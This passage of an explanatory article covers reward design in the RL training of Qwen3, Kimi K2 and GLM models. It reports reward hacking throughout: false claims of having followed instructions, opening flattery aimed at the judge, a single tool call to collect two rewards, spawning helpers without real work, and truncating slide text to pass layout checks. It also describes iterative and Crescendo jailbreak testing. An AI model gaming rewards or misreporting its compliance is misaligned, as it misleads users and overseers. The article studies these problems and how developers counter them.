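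Some of these differences are also small enough to be noise. The team published no error bars, but its standard AIME score is an average over 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, or 1,920 attempts, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of at most about 1.2 points from chance. The 0.5-point drop during General RL could easily be noise. The 1.9-point drop during fusion is harder to attribute to chance, although this calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

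All of this evidence comes from one model, and four of the 13 benchmarks in the comparison are Alibaba's own. The team also reported no run with the stages swapped, so the scores show the effect of General RL after mode fusion but not whether it should come in that order.

### Smaller models learn from the larger ones

The other six Qwen3 models skipped both RL stages. The Qwen team trained them by distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher. The team first trained each student to imitate responses that teachers had generated in both modes. In the second step, called on-policy distillation, the student generated its own responses, and the team trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

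The teacher's probabilities give the student much more to learn from than a reward does. Suppose the student has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 30%, while the teacher gives them 2% and 97%. The student learns which word is wrong and what should replace it, whereas GRPO would give it only a single advantage for the whole response.

The team compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, starting both from the same checkpoint:

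| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation beat RL on every benchmark with a tenth of the compute, although a developer first has to train a strong teacher model. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left that share unchanged.

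This experiment used only mathematics and code queries, so it doesn't test whether distillation can replace General RL. The finished models' scores suggest that distillation passes on the ability to follow explicit instructions more completely than the quality of answers to open requests. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both score 85.0 on IFEval, but on Arena-Hard, Qwen3-32B scores 93.8, Qwen3-8B 85.8 and Qwen3-4B 76.6. Students that copy a teacher's probabilities are also likely to learn any unwanted behaviors the teacher acquired from its reward model.

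### Qwen3-VL and later releases

Later in 2025, Alibaba applied much of the scheme to Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images and video as well as text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes SFT, then distillation, then RL, which again has two parts. Reasoning RL covers mathematics, code, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects in images, all with answers that a rule or a program can verify. It used about 30,000 queries, compared with 3,995 for Qwen3. General RL covers tasks such as describing images, answering questions about them and reading documents, and it rewards instruction following and preference alignment.

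The list of rewards for General RL is shorter, however. It includes rules and model judges, either Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3, which compare each response with a reference answer on several aspects of quality, but no scalar reward model that scores responses without a reference. Preference alignment in Qwen3-VL therefore appears to depend on how closely a response matches the reference answer. That probably makes the reward harder to exploit with pleasing prose. It suits image descriptions, where most of the facts can be checked against the picture, but would suit the dragon story less well. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a related model that also handles audio, likewise lists only rules and language-model judges as rewards.

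In Qwen3-VL, the team also used General RL to correct strong but wrong priors that the models had learned during SFT. It added checkable tasks designed to trigger these priors, such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading complicated clock faces. For example, a model with a strong prior that dogs have four legs will miscount the legs in a picture of a five-legged dog, and a rule can penalise the error.

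The models occasionally mixed languages, repeated themselves or broke the required format, but too rarely for training on ordinary prompts to do much to correct these faults. If a fault appears in one response in a thousand and training samples 16 responses per prompt, fewer than 2% of the groups of 16 will contain the fault, and the rest provide no training signal against it. The Qwen team therefore collected prompts known to provoke these faults and penalised the faults in the responses. If such a prompt produces the fault a quarter of the time, about 99% of groups will contain at least one example.

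The team encountered reward hacking in a separate part of the training, which taught Qwen3-VL to use tools while examining an image. One judge rewarded correct final answers, and another rewarded sensible interpretations of the tool's output. In early experiments, models learned to earn both rewards with a single tool call, however difficult the task. The team added a third reward, which compares the number of calls with a target that a language model estimated from the task's complexity. This removes the incentive to stop after one call, but it could encourage unnecessary calls when the target is too high.

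Alibaba has since disclosed less about general-domain rewards and more about environments, the simulated or real settings in which a model acts and receives feedback. When it updated Qwen3-235B-A22B in July 2025, it split the fused thinking and non-thinking modes into separate versions. DeepLearning.AI's article *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* lists the updated training data and methods as undisclosed, apart from a modified version of GRPO. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on coding tasks that can be verified by running the code, so it has little bearing on open-ended requests.

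Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5 describes RL "scaled across million-agent environments" with increasingly complex tasks. Alibaba's 2026 announcement of Qwen3.8-Max similarly attributes the model's improvement to scaling RL environments and computing power together. The Decoder reports that the Qwen team credits this expansion for the model's ability to keep working on long tasks. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report and lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen3.8-Max learned from a human-preference reward model, as the Qwen3 flagships did.

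## Kimi K2: a model that judges its own answers by rubrics

DeepSeek and Alibaba used separate reward models to score responses to requests such as bedtime stories. Kimi K2, released in mid-2025 by Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, scored its own responses during training. It compared its responses to a prompt against written criteria, and used the comparisons as the reward, a method called self-critique.

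According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentary on the release, many teams had tried using language models to judge qualitative work, but reward hacking had spoiled most of the attempts. The problem could be worse when a policy judges its own work, because it is likely to miss the same flaws when judging as when writing. To counter this, Moonshot kept retraining the judge on tasks with checkable answers.

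That requires a steady supply of fresh answers to checkable problems, which K2 gets by training on both kinds of task together. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi team's technical report, describes one large round of SFT followed by one joint RL stage that includes mathematics, code and open-ended requests, with no separate final stage for general requests. K2 also differs from R1 in answering without long reasoning, as Qwen3 does in non-thinking mode, although its RL used many of the same kinds of problems as R1's.

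### The checkable tasks

Moonshot collected mathematics and science questions with known answers and added logic puzzles such as Sudoku. It measured how often the SFT model solved each problem and kept those of moderate difficulty. Test suites score the solutions to programming tasks, many of which come from real issues and code changes on GitHub. Moonshot could run more than 10,000 of the test environments at once.

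Instruction following needs two kinds of check. If a user asks for an explanation of vaccines in under 150 words that a ten-year-old would understand, code can count the words, but a language model has to judge whether a child would understand the explanation. A policy might learn to end its responses with "I've kept this simple enough for a ten-year-old" because the judge then scores them higher, whether or not the claim is true. Moonshot therefore added a "hack-check layer" to detect responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The instructions came from specialists, an automated method of expanding existing instructions, and a model fine-tuned to write instructions that probe particular weaknesses.

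To discourage K2 from making things up, the team trained another judge to check each sentence for factual claims that nothing in the context supports, such as a document or a tool's output. If a museum's web page gives the opening hours but no prices, the judge should flag the sentence "Entry is free" even if entry really is free, because the reward measures whether the model had grounds for a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

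In the safety tasks, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites harmful requests to get past K2's defences, and a judge with a task-specific rubric decides whether the attack worked. In Moonshot's own safety tests, K2 passed 92% of the harmful-content tests under iterative jailbreaks, which also refine the prompt over many attempts, compared with 73% for R1 and 75% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. K2 passed only 65% under Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, compared with 80% for R1 and 86% for Qwen3.

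Moonshot groups all of these tasks under verifiable rewards, so the term is broader here than in R1. A language model judges safety, faithfulness and part of instruction following, and a policy can exploit those judgments as it can any other judge's.

### Turning K2 into a critic

For open-ended requests, Moonshot calls K2 the actor when it writes responses and the critic when it judges them. *Kimi K2* does not specify whether the two roles share one set of weights throughout RL. The critic starts learning to choose between responses before RL, in the SFT stage, from a mixture of open-source and in-house preference data.

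During RL, the actor writes several responses to a prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs. Model judges are known to favour their own model's writing, but this matters less here because every response comes from K2. Biases toward longer responses or toward whichever response comes first could still affect the rankings, and Moonshot does not mention repeating comparisons in a different order, which DeepSeek did for R1.

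The critic uses three sets of criteria, which Moonshot calls core, prescriptive and human-annotated rubrics. The appendix lists three core rubrics, meant to express the assistant's basic values. Clarity and Relevance favours short answers that stay on the question, discourages long lists, and calls for "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects the assistant to choose. Conversational Fluency and Engagement covers tone, relevant observations and the sparing use of follow-up questions. Objective and Grounded Interaction penalises "unwarranted flattery or excessive praise" and remarks about the query itself, such as how unusual it is.

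None of the three core rubrics mentions accuracy or originality, although Moonshot wants the framework to improve factuality and creativity. The critic's standard for judging a poem must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from the preference data or from the rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction. The appendix doesn't include the data team's rubrics.

The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and the appendix prints two. Under one of them, Initial Praise, responses must not begin "with compliments directed at the user or the question". "Good question!" fits almost any prompt, so if it sways the critic's comparisons even slightly, the policy can gain by adding it everywhere. The rule is easy to apply, but the policy can evade it by moving the compliment to the second sentence. The critic would then have to catch it using the broader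 core rubric.

The Explicit Justification rule targets any sentence that "explains why the response is good" or how it met the request. It stops the policy from trying to persuade the judge with lines such as "This plan covers every point you raised while staying within budget". These lines resemble the false claims of compliance in the instruction-following tasks, except that they may be true. Even then, they give the user no new information. Moonshot probably wrote both rules after seeing these habits in training, but it doesn't report how common they were or what the policy did next.

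Unless Moonshot makes a criterion mandatory, K2 may weigh it against its own "internal priors", so its existing preferences determine some comparisons. This makes K2's ranking more flexible than the weighted rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues tested, but much harder to trace to particular criteria.

### Four responses and six comparisons

Suppose a user writes: "I have two job offers. One pays more, and the other is near my parents. Which should I take?" K2 produces four responses:

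- The direct response recommends the job near the parents and gives two reasons.
- The flattering response says the same but opens with "What a thoughtful question!"
- The list sets out twelve pros and cons and makes no recommendation.
- The conditional response explains that the choice depends on the user's savings and the parents' health, and says which job each situation would favour.

Four responses make six pairs. (Sixteen would make 120, so comparing every pair soon becomes expensive.) The critic might decide them like this:

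| Pair | Winner | Deciding criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, flattering | Direct | Initial Praise |
| Direct, list | Direct | Clarity and Relevance |
| Direct, conditional | Direct | Clarity and Relevance |
| Flattering, list | Flattering | Clarity and Relevance, which outweighs Initial Praise |
| Flattering, conditional | Conditional | Initial Praise |
| List, conditional | Conditional | Clarity and Relevance |

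The direct response wins three comparisons, the conditional one wins two, the flattering one wins one, and the list wins none. RL needs a number for each response, but *Kimi K2* does not disclose how Moonshot turns rankings into numbers. As an illustration, the reward could be the share of comparisons a response wins. The rewards would then be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, putting the direct response 0.5 above average and the conditional response 0.17 above.

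Another possible conversion gives 1 to the overall winner and 0 to the rest. The mean falls to 0.25, so the conditional response, like the list, is now 0.25 below average. Training would then make the conditional response less likely, whereas the previous conversion would make it more likely, even though the critic's ranking is the same.

The conditional response is arguably better advice than the direct one, because nobody can sensibly choose between these jobs without knowing more about the user. It loses because the rubric calls for a single answer. The appendix acknowledges that the framework may favour confident, assertive responses even on ambiguous or subjective questions, and that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result.

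According to the appendix, a second cause is that the prescriptive rules ban disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". But neither of the two published prescriptive rubrics contains this ban. Either the published list is incomplete, or Moonshot reads the Explicit Justification rubric broadly enough to cover remarks about a response's reliability. In both cases, a policy that learns to drop hedges will also drop justified ones.

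### The training objective

K2 uses an objective from Moonshot's earlier model K1.5. For each prompt $x$, the policy produces $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_K}{K}\right], \qquad \ell_i = \left(r_i - \bar{r} - \tau \log \rho_i\right)^2, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

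Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $y_i$, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that prompt. The fraction $\rho_i$ compares the response's probability under the updated policy, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under the policy that produced it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The constant $\tau$ limits how far the policy moves.

The squared term is zero when the logarithm of the fraction equals $(r - \bar{r})/\tau$, so each response has a target. With $\tau = 0.5$ and the share of comparisons won as the reward, the direct response is 0.5 above average, so its target logarithm is 1, or about 2.7 times its old probability. The list is 0.5 below average, so its target is about 0.37 times its old probability. The push weakens as the policy approaches a target, which has a similar effect to GRPO's penalty for drift. In practice the policy can't reach every target, because changing the probability of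 one response also changes the probabilities of others.

Unlike GRPO, this objective does not divide by the standard deviation, so it does not magnify small and possibly meaningless gaps between scores. But ranking can still magnify them. If the critic has to pick a winner in every pair, four almost identical essays could receive rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. How much noise reaches the policy therefore depends on how Moonshot converts the critic's comparisons into rewards, which it has not disclosed.

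The scale of the rewards matters too. On a mathematics problem that half the responses solve, each response's reward is 0.5 above or below the average. Rewarding open-ended responses by the share of comparisons they win gives gaps of about the same size. Scores from 0 to 10 would give gaps ten times as large, and open-ended prompts could then dominate the joint training. GRPO removes differences of scale between prompts by dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. K2's objective keeps these differences, so Moonshot must have balanced the two kinds of reward in some other way.

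Moonshot made three additions to keep the joint training improving in every domain:

- **Token budgets.** Each type of task has a maximum response length. Responses that exceed it are cut off and incur a penalty. Moonshot's stated reason is the cost of long answers outside reasoning tasks, but a limit also gives the policy less room to win comparisons through length alone.
- **An auxiliary loss on curated data.** While RL continues, K2 also learns to imitate a set of hand-selected examples. This "PTX loss", a technique from the InstructGPT paper, is supposed to stop K2 from forgetting valuable material and from fitting too closely to the RL tasks. Qwen3, which lost a little mathematical skill in its later stages, did its SFT and its RL in turn.
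- **A falling temperature.** Early in training, a high sampling temperature makes the responses more varied. This is important for creative writing, since the critic can learn little about which style is better from four versions of the same story. Later, a lower temperature makes the output more consistent.

Moonshot says that the auxiliary loss substantially improves generalisation and that the budgets make responses more economical, but it gives no figures for either.

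### Whether skill at judging carries over

Moonshot's central claim is that the critic gets better at subjective judgements by learning from checkable ones. During RL, the team continually updates the critic on K2's own recent responses to prompts with verifiable rewards. *Kimi K2* does not specify the form of the update. For example, K2 might write two solutions to a problem, and the critic might prefer the more polished one. If the known answer showed that solution to be wrong, training would push the critic toward the other.

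A critic that learns this lesson may become less easily misled by polished writing on other tasks. That should help it judge advice that contains a factual error or a gap in its logic. It seems less likely to help with a condolence letter, because no checkable task teaches the critic which of two correct letters is more tactful. The updates probably can't remove the critic's preference for confident answers either, and may even strengthen it, because a mathematics reward gives no credit for justified doubt.

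Even if no skill transfers, the updates also keep the critic's training data current, at least for checkable tasks. A reward model that never changes has to score responses that look less and less like its training data as the policy improves.

Moonshot supports its claim with the finished model's scores. It ran all of these models without extended reasoning:

| Benchmark | Scored by | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
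| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | Model judge | 85.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 61.5 | 72.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | Model judge | 54.5 | 39.9 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 48.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | Program | 89.8 | 81.1 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| FACTS Grounding (keeping to a document) | Model judges | 88.5 | 68.3 | – | 79.2 | 86.6 |

The 12-point lead in creative writing is striking because self-critique ought to matter most there. But a language model awarded those points, and K2 was trained to earn high ratings from another language model. Human votes on Chatbot Arena are a useful check. On 17 July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models. People liked its answers, though its lead over other companies' models was less clear than in the creative-writing score.

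None of this shows what the critic contributed, because the models also differ in their pretraining data, SFT and much else. Moonshot published scores for the pretrained model and the finished one, but not for the model between SFT and RL. It also reports no ablation, meaning a run that leaves out one component to measure its effect. The most useful ablation would freeze the critic after SFT, train an otherwise identical policy, and ask people which policy's answers they prefer. Moonshot doesn't report how often the critic agrees with people before or after the updates. The claim that judging skill carries over is therefore a plausible hypothesis that is compatible with K2's results.

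### Self-judging on medical questions

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, tested self-judging more directly. They used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own rubric. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of these and tested it on the other 1,000, the benchmark's hard subset. Each response's reward was the share of the rubric's points that a grader gave it.

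In the baseline run, the grader was a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B. In the self-rewarding runs, it was the policy itself, which changed as training went on. GPT-4.1 then scored the results:

| Model | HealthBench Hard |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a fixed grader | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as grader, grading temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Trained with itself as grader, grading temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |

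Most of the improvement came from training on the rubrics, and self-grading added a modest 0.04 to 0.05. Some of that advantage over the fixed grader may be variation between runs, because the two self-graded results differ by 0.014 even though the team had found that temperature hardly affects grading accuracy.

Using the policy as the grader also shortened training steps by up to 30% on the same number of training GPUs and removed the need for separate grading hardware. Each step required about 1,400 verdicts, since the policy wrote four responses to each of 32 prompts and each conversation had an average of 11 criteria. Waiting for a separate grader had taken 70–80% of each step.

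Training did not make Qwen3-32B a worse grader, which is the most relevant finding for K2. HealthBench includes a test of how well a grader's verdicts match those of physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen3-32B scored 0.670 before training with the fixed grader and 0.675 after. During self-rewarding training, its grading skill rose and fell with the length of its responses but did not collapse. The runs did not train the model to grade, so a model can apparently remain a capable judge through many rounds of RL without the kind of correction that K2's critic receives.

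In a further experiment, closer to what Moonshot did, Ye and colleagues added 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's grading to the training data to give the policy an outside standard for its own grading. This helped the weaker Qwen3-8B but not Qwen3-32B. If the same holds for the much larger K2, updating the critic might add little once it is competent. But the added examples showed GPT-4.1 grading against medical rubrics, so the result doesn't test whether training on mathematics or code improves a model's judgment of prose.

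The study also independently tested K2 as a judge. On the test of agreement with physicians, K2 scored 0.693, just behind GPT-4.1 at 0.709 and ahead of Qwen3-32B. K2 was still more lenient than GPT-4.1, giving the untrained Qwen3-32B 0.250 on the hard subset, where GPT-4.1 gave it 0.147. Qwen3-32B gave itself 0.288. Leniency that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally is harmless, because only the differences between them affect the update. But if the grader overlooks particular errors, training does not discourage the policy from making them.

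These results depend heavily on the rubrics. Physicians wrote specific criteria for each conversation, and the grader only had to decide whether a response met each one. K2's critic compares whole responses using a handful of general principles, which leaves more to its own judgment. Ye and colleagues draw this contrast and chose detailed rubrics partly to limit reward hacking. They also cite earlier work showing that a model's biases can accumulate when it trains on its own scores. The gains were smaller when they replaced the physicians' material with synthetic conversations and rubrics.

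Even with good rubrics, the trained model's answers became less concise and less readable as they grew longer, although they also became more complete and paid more attention to context. K2's first core rubric and its token budgets are meant to control clarity and length, so the two designs have complementary strengths. HealthBench has criteria for responding under uncertainty, which K2's published rubrics lack. On that theme, the self-trained grader exceeded the physicians' own average level of agreement.

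### Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3

Moonshot has since extended its use of model judges well beyond conversation. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes generative reward models for chat, coding, search and the production of artifacts such as web pages. They supplement the verified reward in these settings. For example, tests can check that a web page works, and the reward model can then assess whether it looks good and does what the user asked for. Its criteria include helpfulness, an appropriate level of detail and strict instruction following.

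To limit reward hacking, the team now uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the policy does not fit a single set of preferences. It presents these changes as an extension of K2's self-critique reward. However, it does not mention updating the new reward models on checkable tasks, which was the main safeguard in K2, and does not report how much these models or the extra rubrics contributed.

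K2.5 ran into reward hacking while learning a new skill, splitting a large job among several copies of the model. The coordinating model tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot at first rewarded it for starting helpers. The coordinator could then earn this reward by starting many helpers without dividing the work meaningfully. Moonshot added a reward for subtasks that the helpers completed, and gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero, so that by the end of training only the quality of the overall result counted.

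Moonshot also revised the token budgets. It found that a model trained under rigid limits often fails to use extra tokens when they are available, and cuts its reasoning short on hard problems. Its solution, called Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a budget based on the lengths of earlier correct answers. This budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the other phase, the model may use the full length. In Moonshot's test on K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, outputs became 25–30% shorter with almost no loss in performance.

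K2.5 also changed the objective to ignore the update for any token whose probability has moved too far from its value when the policy produced the response. Moonshot found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls, where small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can build up.

Kimi's RL training still includes general requests. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes RL on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model across general, agentic and coding domains, at several levels of reasoning effort.

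## GLM-4.5 and GLM-5: rules, reward models and human answers in one stage

Kimi K2's critic ranked open-ended responses on its own, whereas Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, combined several judges in its GLM models. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, describes a general RL stage with three sources of feedback: fixed rules, human preferences and model judges. Part of the stage targets faults that are too rare for ordinary training to correct, an approach Alibaba also took with Qwen3-VL later that year.

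GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters and, like Qwen3, can answer with or without reasoning first. Zhipu first trained separate specialists in reasoning, agent work and general chat, then trained the base model to imitate millions of their responses. It removed incorrect responses to questions with known answers and used reward models to filter responses to subjective questions. Preference scores therefore influenced the merged model even before general RL, which came last.

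### Broad quality and tool calls

Holistic RL, Zhipu's name for one part of general RL, aims to improve answers to all kinds of requests. It uses only about 5,000 prompts, which Zhipu balanced across 7 broad categories, 33 narrower ones and 139 narrower still, or about 36 prompts for each of the narrowest. Without this balance, the most common kinds of request would dominate the updates.

Each response gets feedback from a reward model and from a language model acting as a judge. The reward model is trained on the choices of human annotators, who compared responses on instruction following, safety, factual correctness and other dimensions. The judge uses one scoring rubric for prompts that have an objectively correct answer and another for the rest. It can check a response about when the Berlin Wall fell against the correct year, but for a wedding toast it has only the rubric's criteria.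 Zhipu combines the two kinds of feedback but doesn't disclose how, so the weight given to human preferences is unknown.

Tool calling has a much stricter reward. For tasks with a clear procedure, annotators wrote down the correct call at each step, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its call has the right format and matches theirs in every field, and 0 otherwise. If the annotators' call for a restaurant booking gives the time as "19:00", a call with "7 pm" gets 0, even if the restaurant's software would accept it. This teaches the model to format calls very consistently, but it also penalises some calls that would have worked.

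Exact matching also can't train a model to plan, because the annotators have already fixed the sequence of calls. For longer tasks, Zhipu let the model act freely in an environment, sometimes with a language model playing the user, and rewarded it only if every call had the right format and a rule or a model judge found the task complete. Zhipu trained separate specialists this way and distilled them into the main model. The step-by-step training with exact matching could run alongside the rest of general RL because its responses were about as long as those for other tasks and it converged at a similar speed.

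### Faults that appear once in a hundred responses

Zhipu found that faults such as language mixing, endless repetition and broken formatting often affected less than 1% of outputs by the time general RL began. Users would still notice them, since a service that handles a million requests a day would produce 10,000 faulty responses at a rate of 1%.

Most groups of responses to ordinary prompts contain no such fault to penalise, the difficulty that Alibaba later faced with Qwen3-VL. At a rate of 1%, the probability that a group of 16 contains at least one is

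$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

A batch of 100 prompts yields 1,600 responses, of which about 16 are faulty.

Zhipu therefore collected prompts that were very likely to trigger the faults and trained on those, which it called Pathology RL. If such a prompt produces the fault 30% of the time, the same 1,600 responses contain about 480 faulty ones, a number that would take 48,000 responses to ordinary prompts. But a prompt that always triggers the fault would be as useless as one that never does, because every response would get the same penalty.

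GRPO gives extra weight to rare faults, as it does to rare successes, which partly compensates for how seldom the faults occur. On real chat prompts, however, responses also differ in quality, so a faulty response may still score above average if its content is good enough.

Zhipu reports that this training lowered the remaining error rates but gives no figures. It also doesn't show whether the improvement carries over from the collected prompts to ordinary ones, where the same fault may have other causes.

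### A thousand steps of instruction following

Zhipu's most informative experiment on general RL concerns instruction following. The team sorted the constraints that users place on a response into 7 major and 151 minor types, and assembled difficult instructions to cover every type. The reward combines fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model, which is a language model that assesses the response.

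One of these signals might not be enough for a request such as "exactly three bullet points on bees, in the tone of a friendly librarian". A rule can count the bullet points but would accept three single words. The critique model can judge the tone, and the reward model might give a low score to an answer that says almost nothing. A trick that raises one score will therefore often lower another, though *GLM-4.5* doesn't specify which component handles which constraints.

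Zhipu ran this training without the other general RL tasks and tracked the model's score on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows a developer's standing instructions (the system message) over several turns of conversation. Over roughly 1,000 steps, the score rose from 64.8 to 77.2, which cut the failures by about a third. The chart in *GLM-4.5* has seven measurements, each higher than the one before. The gains slowed from 7.4 points over the first two intervals to 5.0 over the remaining four.

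The reward and the SysBench score rose together, and the team reports no clear evidence of reward hacking up to that point. The rising score is evidence against reward hacking, because a policy that had only learned to exploit flaws in the reward would have kept gaining reward while its SysBench score stalled or fell. The run was also longer than DeepSeek's test run of roughly 700 steps, in which programming skill fell as the helpfulness reward rose.

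But DeepSeek tracked programming, which its helpfulness reward did not measure, while Zhipu used SysBench to track how well the model obeyed constraints, the same ability it was rewarding. A model could get better at obeying constraints while its prose became stiff or its mathematics got worse, and SysBench would not show either. The tasks also differ, since a program can check many constraints on format or length, which gives the policy less to exploit than a reward based on a general impression of helpfulness. A Codeforces or AIME curve from Zhipu's run would have made the comparison with DeepSeek much more useful.

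The GLM team calls the robustness of its combined feedback crucial, but the chart shows only the run with all three components. A run with the reward model alone would show whether the rules and the critique model prevented reward hacking. Zhipu also doesn't say which model the chart shows. The finished GLM-4.5 scored 81.0 on SysBench. All ten models that Zhipu tested, apart from the smaller GLM-4.5-Air, scored between 79.0 and 83.3.

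### What human raters thought of GLM-4.5

Zhipu also had people rate the finished model on 660 real user prompts. For each batch of comparisons, a single evaluator scored the responses of three models from 0 to 10, in random order and without seeing any reasoning. These are the overall scores and those for text generation, the category closest to open-ended writing:

| Prompts | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Kimi K2 |
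| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, overall | 8.66 | 8.62 | 8.13 |
| English, text generation | 8.61 | 7.83 | 7.06 |
| Chinese, overall | 8.37 | 8.05 | 7.03 |
| Chinese, text generation | 9.00 | 8.59 | 8.28 |
| Other languages, overall | 8.49 | 8.27 | 6.63 |
| Other languages, text generation | 8.90 | 7.86 | 7.62 |

GLM-4.5 had a clearer lead in text generation than it had overall in English. Kimi K2 came last in text generation in all three groups, although a model judge had put it far ahead of its competitors in creative writing. This contrast is a reason to distrust both results a little. Zhipu organised the rating of its own model, one person's taste can shape a whole batch, and text generation includes much besides creative writing. The ratings also do not isolate the effect of general RL, because the three models differ in nearly every stage of training.

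### GLM-5: correctness first, then manner

GLM-5 followed in early 2026, with 744 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu now put a single model through the RL stages in sequence:

1. Reasoning RL mixed mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, in roughly equal shares, with a reward of either 0 or 1. For mathematics and science, Zhipu chose problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models could.
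2. Agentic RL trained the model on long tasks in software engineering, in the command-line terminal and in web search. For coding, Zhipu built more than 10,000 environments in which tests could verify the result.
3. General RL covered the quality of everyday responses.
4. A final round of distillation was meant to restore what the model had lost along the way.

General RL in GLM-5 has three goals. The first, foundational correctness, means avoiding errors that make a response unusable, such as false facts, faulty logic, clumsy language or a misreading of the request. The second, emotional intelligence, covers empathy, insight and a natural manner. The third, task-specific quality, is how well a response does a particular job, such as translation, role-play or writing.

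The GLM-5 team treats correctness as a prerequisite for the other two because a polished response with false information can mislead the user. Zhipu has not disclosed whether the reward enforces this. Suppose someone asks if their sad-looking dog can have some grapes. One response warmly says yes, and another curtly explains that grapes can poison dogs. If the reward adds a point for correctness to a point for empathy, the two responses tie. If it withholds credit for warmth until the facts are right, the second response scores higher.

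### Trading noise against bias

Zhipu scores these qualities with rules and two kinds of reward model. The first, which *GLM-5* calls an outcome reward model, serves the same purpose as the scalar reward models in R1 and Qwen3. Its scores are consistent and it makes training efficient, but a policy can exploit it by learning superficial patterns. The second, a generative reward model, is harder to exploit, according to the team, but its scores vary more.

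Blending the scores reduces these weaknesses but doesn't remove them. Suppose the scalar model always adds a point for bold headings, while the generative model has no such bias but is typically off by a point in either direction. Their average still adds half a point for headings and has random errors of about half a point. Over hundreds of updates, the random errors largely cancel out while the half-point bonus keeps pushing the policy toward headings, so in a long run noise is probably less of a problem than bias. Blending therefore slows the reward hacking, but stops it only if another component penalizes headings.

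Models can also exploit rule-based rewards. GLM-5 learned to make presentation slides through a separate RL process, in which programs checked the slides' code and measured the layout after rendering. The policy learned to satisfy the measurements without improving the slides, for example by cutting off text that didn't fit or manipulating the spacing. Zhipu closed these loopholes by changing the renderer. The share of pages in the correct 16:9 format rose from 40% to 92%, and human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons.

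### Human answers as style anchors

For general RL, Zhipu also used responses written by human experts as examples of style and quality. The team had observed that training only on model-written text makes the output recognisably "model-like", often wordy and formulaic.

GRPO alone can't easily correct that manner, because it only compares the policy's own responses with one another. If all 16 condolence letters in a group open with the same stock sentence, even a perfect judge has no letter without it to reward. A letter by a skilled human writer gives the policy an example it would almost never have produced itself.

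*GLM-5* doesn't specify how the human responses are used in training. Zhipu could have trained the policy to imitate them, much as Moonshot did with curated examples in K2. It could also have added them to the group as high-scoring responses, or given them to a judge as a standard of comparison. Imitation teaches the model to copy the writers' wording directly, whereas a judge with a human reference can reward a response for sounding natural in its own way. The team doesn't report how many human responses it used or test the model without them, so the idea is sensible but its effect is unmeasured.

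### Distillation across stages

Each RL stage improves the model at its own tasks and may damage what it learned before. Qwen3-32B lost a little mathematical and programming skill after reasoning RL, and Zhipu had found while working on GLM-4.5 that such losses can be hard to undo. It trained a small experimental model on mathematics, raising the limit on response length in stages from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. The early limits trained the model to write shorter responses, and further RL at the full length did not fully reverse the effect. The model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, while a run that allowed 64,000 tokens from the start scored 83.4%. General RL on short everyday answers could conceivably do similar harm, though it doesn't impose such a limit on mathematics problems.

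GLM-5's remedy is to let earlier versions of the model teach the latest one. Zhipu keeps the final checkpoint of each earlier stage as a teacher and draws prompts from that teacher's own training set. As in Qwen3's on-policy distillation, the student (here the current model) writes a response, and each token gets its own advantage:

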